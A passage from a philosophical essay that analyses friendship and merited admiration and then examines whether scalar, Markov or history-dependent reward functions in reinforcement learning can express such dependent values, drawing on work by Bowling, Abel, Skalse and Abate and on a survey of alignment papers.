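Ana could try to avoid this by forgetting her theory and letting herself care about Ben. Stocker accepts that this may be possible, but he doubts that it makes for a satisfying life. She would need a mental alarm clock to remind her now and then to check whether the friendship was still producing enough good. Her reasons would also still differ from her motives, the split he calls schizophrenia.

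### Does valuing friendship mean wanting more of it?

T. M. Scanlon reached a related conclusion in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by asking what people who value friendship think they have reason to do. His answer, quoted in Hurka's *Value and Friendship* (2006), is that they see reasons above all to be good friends: to be loyal, to care about their friends' interests, to stay in touch and spend time together. They may also have reasons to help friendships flourish elsewhere, but Scanlon thinks the reasons to be a good friend take priority when the two conflict. For example, nobody would be impressed by how much a man valued friendship if he betrayed one friend to make several new ones.

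Scanlon aimed this at *teleological* views, which hold that value gives people reasons to bring about more of what is good. Such a view seems to recommend the betrayal, since several friendships are better than one. Hurka replies that a teleological view can condemn the betrayal if it accepts three further claims:

- Friendship is a higher-level good. It consists in having the right attitudes to the other goods and evils in a friend's life.
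- Those goods and evils have *agent-relative* value, so a friend's happiness has more value from one's own point of view than a stranger's does.
- The attitudes that make up a friendship have less value than the things they are about.

An invented calculation shows how these claims work together. Suppose betrayal would reduce Ben's well-being by 10, and Ana should give his well-being three times the weight of a stranger's, so the betrayal counts as a loss of 30. If it would lead to four new friendships among strangers, each involving attitudes worth 4, the gain is only 16, and Ana should stay loyal. But eight such friendships would be worth 32, so by this calculation she should betray him. A teleologist could avoid this result by adding a large penalty for disloyalty, or could accept that a large enough benefit might justify betraying a friend. On Scanlon's account, Ana shouldn't compare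 these totals at all, because the priority of loyalty doesn't depend on how many friendships she could produce.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists hold that acts are right according to how much good they bring about. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) defends a version of this view but accepts that examples like Stocker's reveal a real problem. In one of Railton's own examples, a friend praises John for the care he takes of his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help when they are in a good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He adds that he is fond of her and gets a lot of satisfaction from helping her. Railton thinks Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this. John takes her into account, but she and their marriage seem to matter to him only as an opportunity to do good.

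Railton's solution is to separate the standard that makes an act right from the way people make decisions. A *subjective* consequentialist tries to work out which act will do the most good for each choice. A *sophisticated* consequentialist wants to live a life that does the most good, but is not especially attached to deciding that way. If calculation spoils friendships, the sophisticated consequentialist has good reason to stop calculating about friends.

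Railton compares this to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. A coach advises him to pay more attention to the game itself, and he comes to love it. He also plays better, and would have dropped the plan if he hadn't. He doesn't have to hide any of this from himself, which answers Stocker's worry about the alarm clock. Similarly, someone may notice that happy people tend to be loyal to their friends. Railton says this person must ask how to *be* a loyal friend and not just how to seem like one, since the happy people weren't happy merely because they seemed loyal.

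Railton also disputes the idea that aiming at friendship means overlooking the friend. He argues that happy experiences are part of happiness rather than causes of it, and that friends likewise "partially constitute" friendships. Ana can therefore value friendship for its own sake without treating Ben as a means of producing it. This seems to be the right account of valuing friendship, although it leaves open Stocker's question of whether another friend would do as well.

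A commitment to a person also doesn't have to outweigh every other commitment to be genuine. Someone with a spouse and a child can care about each for their own sake, although at most one can come first when their needs conflict. Railton asks whether the person has reasons to act that don't derive from some other concern. In his example of a couple who live apart, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, because she seems depressed. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows this might have done more good. Railton accepts that, on his theory, Juan acted wrongly. But Juan may still have the best character available to him, because if he were the kind of person who would have stayed at home, he might be more cynical and do less good over his life.

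Juan would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this kind of condition is the problem, whatever the person's motive at the moment. In their view, the conditions that govern a relationship help to make it the kind of relationship it is. Someone who feels real affection but would leave as soon as leaving produced more good overall may not be a friend. Railton had partly anticipated this objection. He replied that most commitments are conditional, and that a critic must show that a particular condition would destroy the relationship. But he also wrote that if the slightest change could end a relationship, it would be strained to call it genuine affection rather than infatuation.

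*The Alienation Objection*, a guide to utilitarian replies, describes another strategy, which is to say that utilitarian motivation already includes direct concern for particular people. A utilitarian who cares about everyone's well-being could then care about Ben's for his sake. That would give Ana a reason to be kind to him, but it doesn't by itself explain why she should be closer to him than to anyone else.

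Much of the disagreement is about which moral theories leave room for friendship. Stocker and Railton agree that the visitor who came only out of duty had the wrong kind of motive for a friend. The debate with Cocking and Oakley is also about what would make him stop coming.

### Friendship in the experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) introduced an imaginary device that could give people any experiences they wanted. Railton writes that a person using it couldn't tell their life from one in which they had achieved everything they could want. He reports that most people still recoil from the idea, because what they actually do and are seems to matter to them as well as how life appears.

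Suppose someone asks the machine for forty years with a close friend. The user will have everything about friendship that can be felt from the inside, including memories of old jokes and quarrels, confidence in the friend's loyalty, and perhaps sincere goodwill toward the friend. But if the friend is only a pattern of experiences, nobody is there to return that goodwill, so there is no friendship. The user is mistaken about the friend's loyalty and never shared those forty years with anyone.

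The example shows only that the feeling of friendship doesn't guarantee friendship. It doesn't refute hedonism, because a hedonist can agree that the user has no friend and still deny that the user is any worse off. Other people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to friendship, such as a fear that it will break down.

Other people's behaviour doesn't guarantee it either, as the hospital visit showed. Stocker suggests, somewhat speculatively, that modern philosophers neglected motives because they thought like legislators, who want people to do certain things and can see what people do more easily than why. He also thinks people mistake an effect for its cause. Good relationships bring pleasure, so people are tempted to treat the pleasure as the aim and the relationship as an unreliable way to get it.

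The conditions that come out of this debate are:

1. Each person wishes the other well for the other's own sake. This concerns motive, and it also brings in a further value if goodwill is good in itself, as it is on Hurka's recursive account. An onlooker can't see it directly, although costly help that nobody else knows about would be good evidence.
2. Each knows about the other's goodwill, and neither has faked it. This concerns a further value, honesty. An onlooker may catch a lie but can't easily establish that there is none.
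3. They act as friends do, by helping each other, keeping in touch and spending time together. This concerns behaviour, and an onlooker can observe it.
4. They have come to know each other through a shared past. This concerns history. Someone who was there could observe it, but someone who saw one conversation could not.
5. Their goodwill would survive at least some changes that made the friendship less rewarding. This concerns motive, and an onlooker can test it only when such a change happens.

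### The love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness

Admiration can be one-sided. A physicist may admire Isaac Newton, who knows nothing about it, and nobody thinks this makes the admiration defective. Whether admiration is merited depends mainly on its object.

Adam Smith wrote in part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (first published in 1759) that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", using "lovely" to mean deserving of love. Likewise, they want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, and someone can be praiseworthy without ever receiving praise. Smith argued that the wish to be praiseworthy does not come from the wish for praise.

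Smith's evidence was how people react to undeserved praise and to deserving praise they don't get. He thought a woman who wears heavy make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, because they ought to remind her of what people would say if they saw her real skin. When people applaud a man for something he didn't do, or for motives he didn't have, they are really applauding someone else. Some people enjoy such applause anyway, which Smith called vanity. He also observed that people can take comfort in having acted well even when nobody has noticed.

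Smith thought society needs people to want both approval and to deserve it. If they wanted only approval, they would have reason to fake their virtues and hide their vices. Wanting to deserve approval gives them a reason to become the kind of people they would like others to take them for. A scientist who wants only admiration can publish invented data as long as nobody will find out, but one who wants to merit admiration gains nothing by inventing data.

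Praise still matters on this account, partly because it is evidence of merit, and people give it more weight when they are less certain of their own merit. Smith observed that poets are often anxious about how the public will receive their work, because even they find it hard to be sure that a poem is good. Mathematicians can be more certain that their results are true and important, so they tend to care less about the public's opinion. Smith had heard that the public neglected Newton's *Principia* for several years, and he doubted that this disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. A poet may therefore want applause as a sign that the poem is good, which gives the poet a reason to discount applause from people who haven't read it.

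Smith's examples are persuasive, but they don't prove that the two desires have separate origins. A child who has often seen fraud exposed might learn to dislike unearned praise because it tends to end badly. Someone could accept that explanation and still agree with Smith that adults have both desires and can tell them apart.

### When is admiration fitting?

Smith's account leaves open what it is to be praiseworthy. One answer, the *fitting-attitude* account, explains value through the attitudes that things deserve. Franz Brentano proposed a version in 1889, when he identified the good with what it is correct to love, and A. C. Ewing developed another in the 1940s. For admiration, it says:

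*x* is admirable if and only if it is fitting to admire *x*.

Similar definitions exist for what is enviable, shameful or funny. The account explains why it would be strange to call a discovery admirable but deny that admiring it was ever appropriate.

The definition concerns the value of the thing admired, such as the discovery, not the value of admiring it. Someone could therefore reject the fitting-attitude account, holding that the discovery's worth does not depend on attitudes, and still accept that admiration is worth more when its object is worth admiring.

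The definition would also be circular if admiration were just the feeling that something is admirable. Defenders can try to identify admiration in some other way, for instance by how it feels and by the wish to imitate that often comes with it. The word "fitting" is harder to explain. Many philosophers have tried to explain it in terms of reasons, so that admiring something is fitting when there is enough reason to admire it. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of value similarly says that to be good is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond in certain ways.

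### A threat is the wrong kind of reason

Threats pose a problem for explaining fittingness through reasons. An evil demon might threaten to inflict terrible pain on people unless they admire him. They would have an excellent reason to admire him, but he wouldn't be admirable. If fitting admiration were simply admiration that people have enough reason to feel, his threat would make him admirable. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discussed it at length in "The Strike of the Demon" (2004).

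The same thing can happen without demons. Suppose the head of a laboratory damages the career of anyone who doesn't admire him, and is good at detecting insincerity. Really admiring him would be useful to his staff because it would make them safer, but it wouldn't make his discoveries any better.

An obvious response is to count only reasons that come from the object of the attitude, such as the quality of the director's experiments, and to exclude the benefits of having the attitude, such as the safety his staff gain by admiring him. But the two kinds of reason are easy to confuse, because it is also a fact about the director that he punishes people who don't admire him.

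Another response is that a fact is the right kind of reason for admiration only if it both justifies the admiration and is the feature the person admires. Staff who admired him to protect their careers wouldn't usually admire him for threatening them. This handles the ordinary case, but a demon could instead demand that people admire him precisely for his determination to punish them.

Some philosophers say instead that the demon's threat gives people a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to try to make themselves admire it, perhaps by taking a pill, but no reason to admire it. This fits the fact that people usually can't start admiring someone just by thinking about a reward for it, but can by looking closely at a good experiment. Others think that fittingness is too basic to define in terms of reasons. That removes the problem, but the fitting-attitude account then explains less about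 what makes an attitude fit.

Although the dispute about the definition continues, hardly anyone thinks the demon deserves admiration. When they judge cases, people seem able to tell deserved admiration from useful admiration before they can state the rule they are using.

### Fitting and good to have

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson identified a broader form of the same confusion in papers from 2000, including "The Moralistic Fallacy". They argued that philosophers often conclude that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. In another of their examples, someone has a rich and generous friend who is touchy about envy and will stop sharing if he suspects it. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it does not affect whether his possessions are enviable.

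With admiration, it is easy to make the opposite mistake of concluding that someone deserves it because it would do some good. A person can deserve admiration even if it would do no good, and the reverse is also possible, as these invented cases show.

| | Good to have | Bad to have |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration that fits | A student admires a sound proof and learns from it | A researcher admires a rival's discovery and gives up in despair |
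| Admiration that doesn't fit | The staff admire a mediocre director and keep their jobs | A student admires a fraud and copies his methods |

D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished two ways an emotion can fail to fit. It has the wrong "shape" when its object lacks the kind of feature that the emotion presents it as having, as when someone admires a plagiarist for his originality. It has the wrong "size" when it is too strong or too weak. Admiring a competent piece of homework as much as Newton's *Principia* is too strong a response, even though the homework deserves some credit.

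Praise is a poor guide to merit, partly because people give it for its effects. Stocker imagines a patient in a psychiatric hospital who asks when he will be released. The psychiatrist replies, "Very soon," but the patient discovers that the psychiatrist tells patients whatever he thinks it would be good for them to hear. The patient might still be able to work out what the psychiatrist really believes, but they are no longer having an ordinary conversation about the facts. Stocker used the case to discuss inquiry, but the same problem arises when a teacher praises every proof to encourage the class. The praise may be kind and even helpful, but the students can't tell from it whether their proofs are any good.

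People can also admire something silently, so merited admiration doesn't require praise, whereas friendship does require some observable behaviour. It is harder to say whether the admirer must be competent. If someone admires a real discovery only because a newspaper praised it, their admiration fits its object, but partly by luck. Smith's poet would have reason to value it less than the admiration of someone who understood the work. A high degree of understanding is therefore probably better treated as making admiration more valuable than as a requirement for merit.

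That leaves four conditions for merited admiration:

1. The thing admired is good in the way that the admirer takes it to be. This concerns a further value, such as the truth and importance of a discovery. An onlooker can judge it only by examining the discovery, and may need expert knowledge to do so.
2. The person who receives the credit actually did it. This concerns history. An onlooker can check it if there are honest records or witnesses.
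3. The admirer admires it for what makes it good, and not because of a threat or a reward. This concerns motive. An onlooker can ask, but the director's frightened staff would have every reason to give the right answer.
4. The admiration is in proportion to what was achieved. This compares an attitude with a further value. An onlooker can hear how strong the praise is, but must judge separately how strongly the person feels and how much the achievement is worth.

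## Can a reward function express a value that depends on other values?

An onlooker would struggle to check several of the conditions for friendship and merited admiration. Suppose for now that the designer of a reward function can see every relevant fact, including people's motives and the quality of their work. The remaining question is whether a single number can encode the value.

### Merited admiration as a formula

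Let *a* be 1 if people admire a scientist's work and 0 if they don't, and let *m* be 1 if the work merits admiration and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose merited admiration scores 1, unmerited admiration scores −1, and no admiration scores 0.

The simplest reward to try is an additive one, αa + βm + c. With this formula, admiration always changes the score by α. If the work has merit, admiration should raise the score from 0 to 1, so α must be positive. If the work has no merit, admiration should lower the score from 0 to −1, so α must be negative. No number is both, so no additive reward puts even the order right. A term for the combination solves the problem:

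r = −a + 2am

| Case | Intended score | Closest additive reward, m − 0.5 | −a + 2am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, ignored | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Discovery, ignored | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fraud, admired | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Discovery, admired | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The additive reward in the table has the smallest squared error when the four cases count equally. It gives admiration no weight, because admiration raises the value in one case as much as it lowers it in the other.

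Dependence alone therefore doesn't prevent a scalar reward from expressing a value. Two yes-or-no conditions produce four cases. A formula with a constant, a term for each condition and a term for the combination has four coefficients, so it can match any four scores. The five conditions for friendship produce 32 cases. Someone who thinks friendship has value only when all five hold needs a single term, the product of all five, while someone who gives each partial combination its own value may need all 32 terms. The designer doesn't have to settle the dispute about organic unities, because the same formula can be written as a(2m − 1), which makes the value of admiration (a) conditional on merit (m), or as −a + 2am, which adds a bonus for the whole.

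Admiration should also be in proportion to the achievement. If *a* and *m* can take any value from 0 to 1, the reward a(2m − a) still gives the four scores in the table, and for any given *m* it is highest when *a* equals *m*. For a competent piece of homework with a merit of 0.2, mild admiration of 0.2 scores 0.04 and full admiration scores −0.6.

But the reward function needs merit as an input. Suppose 80 percent of the work that people admire deserves it. A reward function that receives only *a* can at best give all admiration its average score, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Admiration for a fraud would then earn 0.6 when it should earn −1. Whether a system could infer merit from data is a separate problem. A designer could instead supply "merited admiration" and "unmerited admiration" as two inputs and subtract the second from the first. That reward is additive, but only because whoever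 prepared the inputs has already accounted for the dependence on merit.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Reinforcement learning researchers often make a much more general assumption, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the *reward hypothesis*: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

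They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
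- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative is C in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*. The axioms don't rule out complex values, because the function gives a number to each whole history and the axioms don't restrict how that number relates to the history's parts. A history in which a scientist fakes data and wins a prize can have a utility of −1 even if the prize alone would seem good.

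The restriction comes from how reinforcement learning usually works. Standard algorithms need a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the present step and not on what came before. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same event *t* comes before two histories, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Utility then has the form

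u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history *h* with *t* placed in front. An earlier event may weaken a preference about what follows, or remove it, but can't reverse it.

Whether admiration is better or worse than neglect can depend on whether it is merited. Suppose a scientist either makes a discovery or fakes one, and a year later people either admire the work or ignore it. Admiration is better than neglect by 1 after a discovery and worse by 1 after a fraud. If the second year's reward depends only on what happens in that year, the advantage of admiration in each case is r(admire) − r(ignore) multiplied by some nonnegative number. The two results therefore can't have opposite signs, which is the same problem the additive formula has, with two years in place of two inputs.

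### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found similar failures in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They asked whether a Markov reward could pick out a chosen set of acceptable policies, or reproduce a chosen ranking of policies or of histories. They proved that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Always going north is acceptable and so is always going east, but mixing directions isn't. If the robot's state consists only of its position, no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than all the others.

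A smaller example of theirs shows why. An agent passes through two rooms, each with two buttons, and must press a different button in each room. Let V(1,2) be the total reward for pressing button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second. If each press earns its own reward and doesn't affect where the agent goes, then

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. Honesty between friends can pose the same problem. If Ana wants to give two friends the same account of a quarrel, the value of what she tells one depends on what she told the other.

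Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure, based on linear programming, for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

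### Adding the past to the state

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the past. If a scientist's record shows whether the work was genuine, the reward function can distinguish admiration for genuine work from admiration for faked work, and assign 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Likewise, an agent that remembers which button it pressed in the first room can earn its reward for pressing the other button in the second room.

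This remedy is completely general if memory is free. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on history:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for an event is the change it makes to the value of the whole history so far. Suppose Ana's friendship with Ben adds 1 each year for ten years, so the history is worth 10. Ben then betrays her so badly that, in her view, most of the friendship is spoiled. The whole history is now worth 2, so the reward for the betrayal is 2 − 10 = −8. A Markov reward that registered only the betrayal would give the same penalty after ten years of friendship as after ten days.

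A reward based on an agent's full history requires the agent to remember that history. If one of ten kinds of event happens each day, a 30-day month has 10³⁰ possible histories, and a learner will never see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards based on unrestricted histories. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent might be unable to compute such a reward.

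Designers can keep the state smaller by storing only the parts of the past that affect the reward. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and bases the reward on that state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine's state only has to record which metal the agent picked up. If the agent can observe this state along with its surroundings, the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms work. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), research on history-dependent rewards has mostly tried to build such enlarged states, not new learning algorithms.

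A crude machine for friendship might count shared meals up to three, reset to zero after a deception, and reward a visit only when the count is three. That takes four states. Tracking ten friends separately takes 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, which is far fewer than 10³⁰. Some patterns need more memory than any finite machine has. For example, no finite machine could check whether two people had done each other exactly the same number of favours over an unlimited period.

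The designer must also know what to store. A record of three shared meals is a poor proxy for having got to know someone, and if the relevant conditions are as open-ended as Dancy suggests, no finite record could cover them all.

### Combining separate goods

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied three families of goals that pose further problems for reward functions. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly, so identifying the best policy is not enough.

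In *multi-objective* problems, the agent earns several separate rewards, and a rule compares policies by their expected totals. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. Suppose three policies earn totals for friendship and achievement of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the rule ranks each policy by the lower of its two totals. The balanced policy ranks first, with a score of 4 to the others' 0. But for any positive weights, a weighted sum ranks at least one of the lopsided policies higher. If both weights are 1, for example, the lopsided policies score 10 each and the balanced policy scores 8.

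This is consistent with the success of −a + 2am, because that formula combines facts about the same moment before anything is added up. For example, one researcher might win admiration on Monday for worthless work and do excellent work on Tuesday that nobody notices. Another might do excellent work on Monday, win admiration for it that day, and do nothing on Tuesday. Both have one day of admiration and one day of merit, so no rule applied to those totals can tell them apart. Applying the formula to each day and adding the results gives −1 for the first researcher and 1 for the second. Merited admiration can therefore be captured by combining the two values within each step, which Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem does affect the view that a good life needs both friendship and achievement, and that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

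A reward function also can't reproduce strict priorities, except in degenerate cases. If the priority Scanlon gave to loyalty means that no benefit could justify any risk of betrayal, it violates continuity. Suppose A is staying loyal to a friend while two strangers become friends, B is staying loyal while they don't, and C is betraying the friend. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, but any gamble with some chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B.

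A large penalty for betrayal comes close to giving loyalty strict priority. If at most 1,000 friendships worth 4 each are ever at stake, a penalty of 5,000 ensures that an action certain to betray a friend is never worthwhile. But a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal would lower the expected reward by only 0.005, so a single new friendship would outweigh it. This seems acceptable, because loyal people often take tiny risks with their friendships, for instance by introducing friends who may not get on. Strict priority is therefore probably too strong an account of what loyalty requires.

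### Risk and the outcomes that didn't happen

Skalse and Abate's second family involves caution. A cautious agent might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average of 5.5. Economists often model such caution with a curve that flattens as the total rises, such as a square root. The certain option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that no second Markov reward can have totals that always equal a curved version of the original totals, at least when the discount γ is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward doesn't record that. Adding a running total to the state would solve the problem, because the reward could then be the increase in the total's square root.

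It is harder to use memory to capture a value that depends on what might have happened. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, because a toss is fair. Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that if giving the sweet to either child is equally good, an even chance of each is just as good. Yet the value of one child getting the sweet seems to depend on the chance the other child had, which isn't part of what either child ends up with.

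The usual reply is to describe the outcome more fully. "She got the sweet after a fair toss" and "she got the sweet because her mother picked her" can then have different utilities, which removes the conflict with independence. This is the Moorean strategy of putting the context into the description. It has the same drawback, since the designer must know that fairness belongs in the description.

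*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox as another challenge to independence. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. No utility function for money alone fits both choices. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from what they do in pursuit of them. This response works if people regard their Allais choices as mistakes, but some people still endorse them after seeing the conflict.

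### A friend who would have stayed

The remaining family is *modal* goals, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back.

Friendship seems to require that the friends' goodwill would survive at least some changes that made the friendship less rewarding. Suppose Ben would still visit Ana if she lost her money, but Carl wouldn't. Ana stays rich all her life, and both men visit every week. If a reward function's only input is the visits, it must give both friendships the same total reward.

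Skalse and Abate let the modal reward depend on the environment's rules as well as on what happens. For Ana, those rules include how Ben and Carl would react to her losing her money. They proved that in any one known environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way the modal reward does, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. They find the first result unsatisfying because the designer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to cope with environments that nobody has mapped.

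Abel and colleagues found a related case in which a task requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favour a policy that would act correctly there over one that wouldn't. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so there is no sensible reason to prefer either. This reply is more convincing for a robot than for a friend, because if Cocking and Oakley are right about the conditions that govern a relationship, Ana has a reason to prefer Ben's friendship even if nothing ever tests it.

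If we assume every fact is visible, a designer can respond by adding "would stay if she became poor" to the state. The reward can then differ for Ben and Carl, and the difficulty becomes finding out which of them would stay.

### Values without a common scale

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers of value are most likely to reject. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that anyone who writes down a reward function assumes that every pair of experiences can be ranked, including a walk on the beach and a breakfast. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases a similar objection on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for a designer to find.

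The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, being *on a par*. Suppose Ana must choose between staying near Ben and moving abroad for a job in which she could do work that deserves admiration, and neither option seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the new job would make moving better, yet it plainly wouldn't settle the matter. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, whereas Chang argues that they can be on a par.

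A sceptic may say that Ana just doesn't know which option is better. Chang answers with a case that ignorance is less likely to explain. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastier. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original, but still not better than the coffee. The taster is unlikely to be missing any facts about how the drinks taste to them.

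Real numbers can't represent this pattern. If staying and moving have the same score, then moving with an extra £100 must score higher than staying. If their scores differ, one option is already better. A scalar reward can still lead Ana to a permissible choice, since both options are permissible, but it misrepresents how they compare, and an extra £100 will sometimes determine which one it favours. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the data used in AI alignment generally rest on the same assumption that options are always comparable, since people must pick one of two answers and can't report that the two are incomparable.

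Defenders of completeness reply that someone who ranks neither option above the other might swap the better-paid job for staying near Ben, and then swap staying near Ben for the same job without the extra £100. Each exchange seems permissible, but together they leave her £100 worse off with nothing in return. She can avoid this by refusing any exchange that leaves her with something worse than an option she has already given up. Her choices would then depend on her past, so a system that imitated her would again need memory.

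Whether values are hard to compare is a separate question from whether they depend on other values. Merited admiration depends on merit, yet its four cases have a definite order. Two simple values, such as freedom from two very different pains, might be hard to compare even though neither depends on anything else.

### Preferences about one's own mind

Researchers who try to infer what people want often model a person as a reward function and a planning method. Some preferences fit this model badly because they are about the person's own beliefs and desires. For example, a man who trusts his friend may avoid evidence that the friend is disloyal. He says he doesn't want to start doubting his friend, but he also says he wants to know the truth.

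Preferences about knowledge are fairly easy to write down once the state includes what people believe. Let *b* be 1 if Ana believes in Ben's goodwill and *g* be 1 if the goodwill is real, and let each be 0 otherwise. If a true belief is worth 1, a false one −1 and no belief 0, the reward is −b + 2bg. This is the same formula as for merited admiration.

Preferences about preferences raise a harder problem, because a system that acts on people's desires may also be able to change them. Suppose Ana values her life with friends at 10 and a solitary life at 2, but would value the solitary life at 12 if a machine altered her tastes. She should keep her friends if we judge by her present desires, since 10 is more than 2. If we judge by the desires she would have afterwards, the machine should alter her and isolate her, since 12 is more than 10. A reward function can encode either standard, but the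 designer has to choose between them, and Ana may have views about that too. She might welcome coming to enjoy solitude through experience but resent it if someone had engineered the change. The reward would then depend on how her tastes changed as well as on what they became, so calculating it would require a record of her past.

### Can some reward always be found?

The defenders mostly reply by adding inputs, history or counterfactual facts to the state so that the reward can depend on them. This handles every example of dependence so far, including merited admiration, but it doesn't help with goals that violate completeness or continuity. Bowling and colleagues observe that using several numbers instead of one makes reward more expressive only by giving up at least one axiom. For instance, Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a multidimensional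 reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to notice what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, though they don't advise abandoning reward. Abel and Ho's more recent *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a reward as part of a language whose meaning lies in the preferences it expresses. On this view, two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. Abel and Ho speculate that every account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. This is a weaker claim than the reward hypothesis, since a preference relation may be incomplete or contain strict priorities.

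Skalse and Abate concede that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some scalar Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer can give 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But to write such a reward for friendship, the designer would already have to know what a good friend does in every situation. The reward would also rank imperfect friends badly, which matters because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Over 100 days, someone who acts as a good friend would on 99 days and betrays the friend on the other would score 99, while someone who merely forgets two visits would score 98.

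## Can such a value be learned from human choices and ratings?

The designer in the last section could see every relevant fact, including people's motives and the merit of their work. A learning system observes only what people do and say, and two reward functions that assign different values to merited admiration may fit that evidence equally well.

### What alignment researchers use as data

Most work on aligning AI with human values uses people's preferences as evidence of what they value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common this is. They started from four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.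 Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whether it bases them on preferences or on principles.

They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, and principles did in 9 percent. The team decided to check whether papers defined value only after a first reading showed how few did.

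The sample behind these figures ends in 2024 and probably overstates the field's reliance on preferences, because the four starting papers are about learning from preferences. Readers agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was just 0.22. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 86 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

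None of the 13 questions is about whether one value depends on another. One is about whether there is a single kind of value (monism) or several (pluralism), but a paper can count as pluralist without recognising that any value depends on another.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

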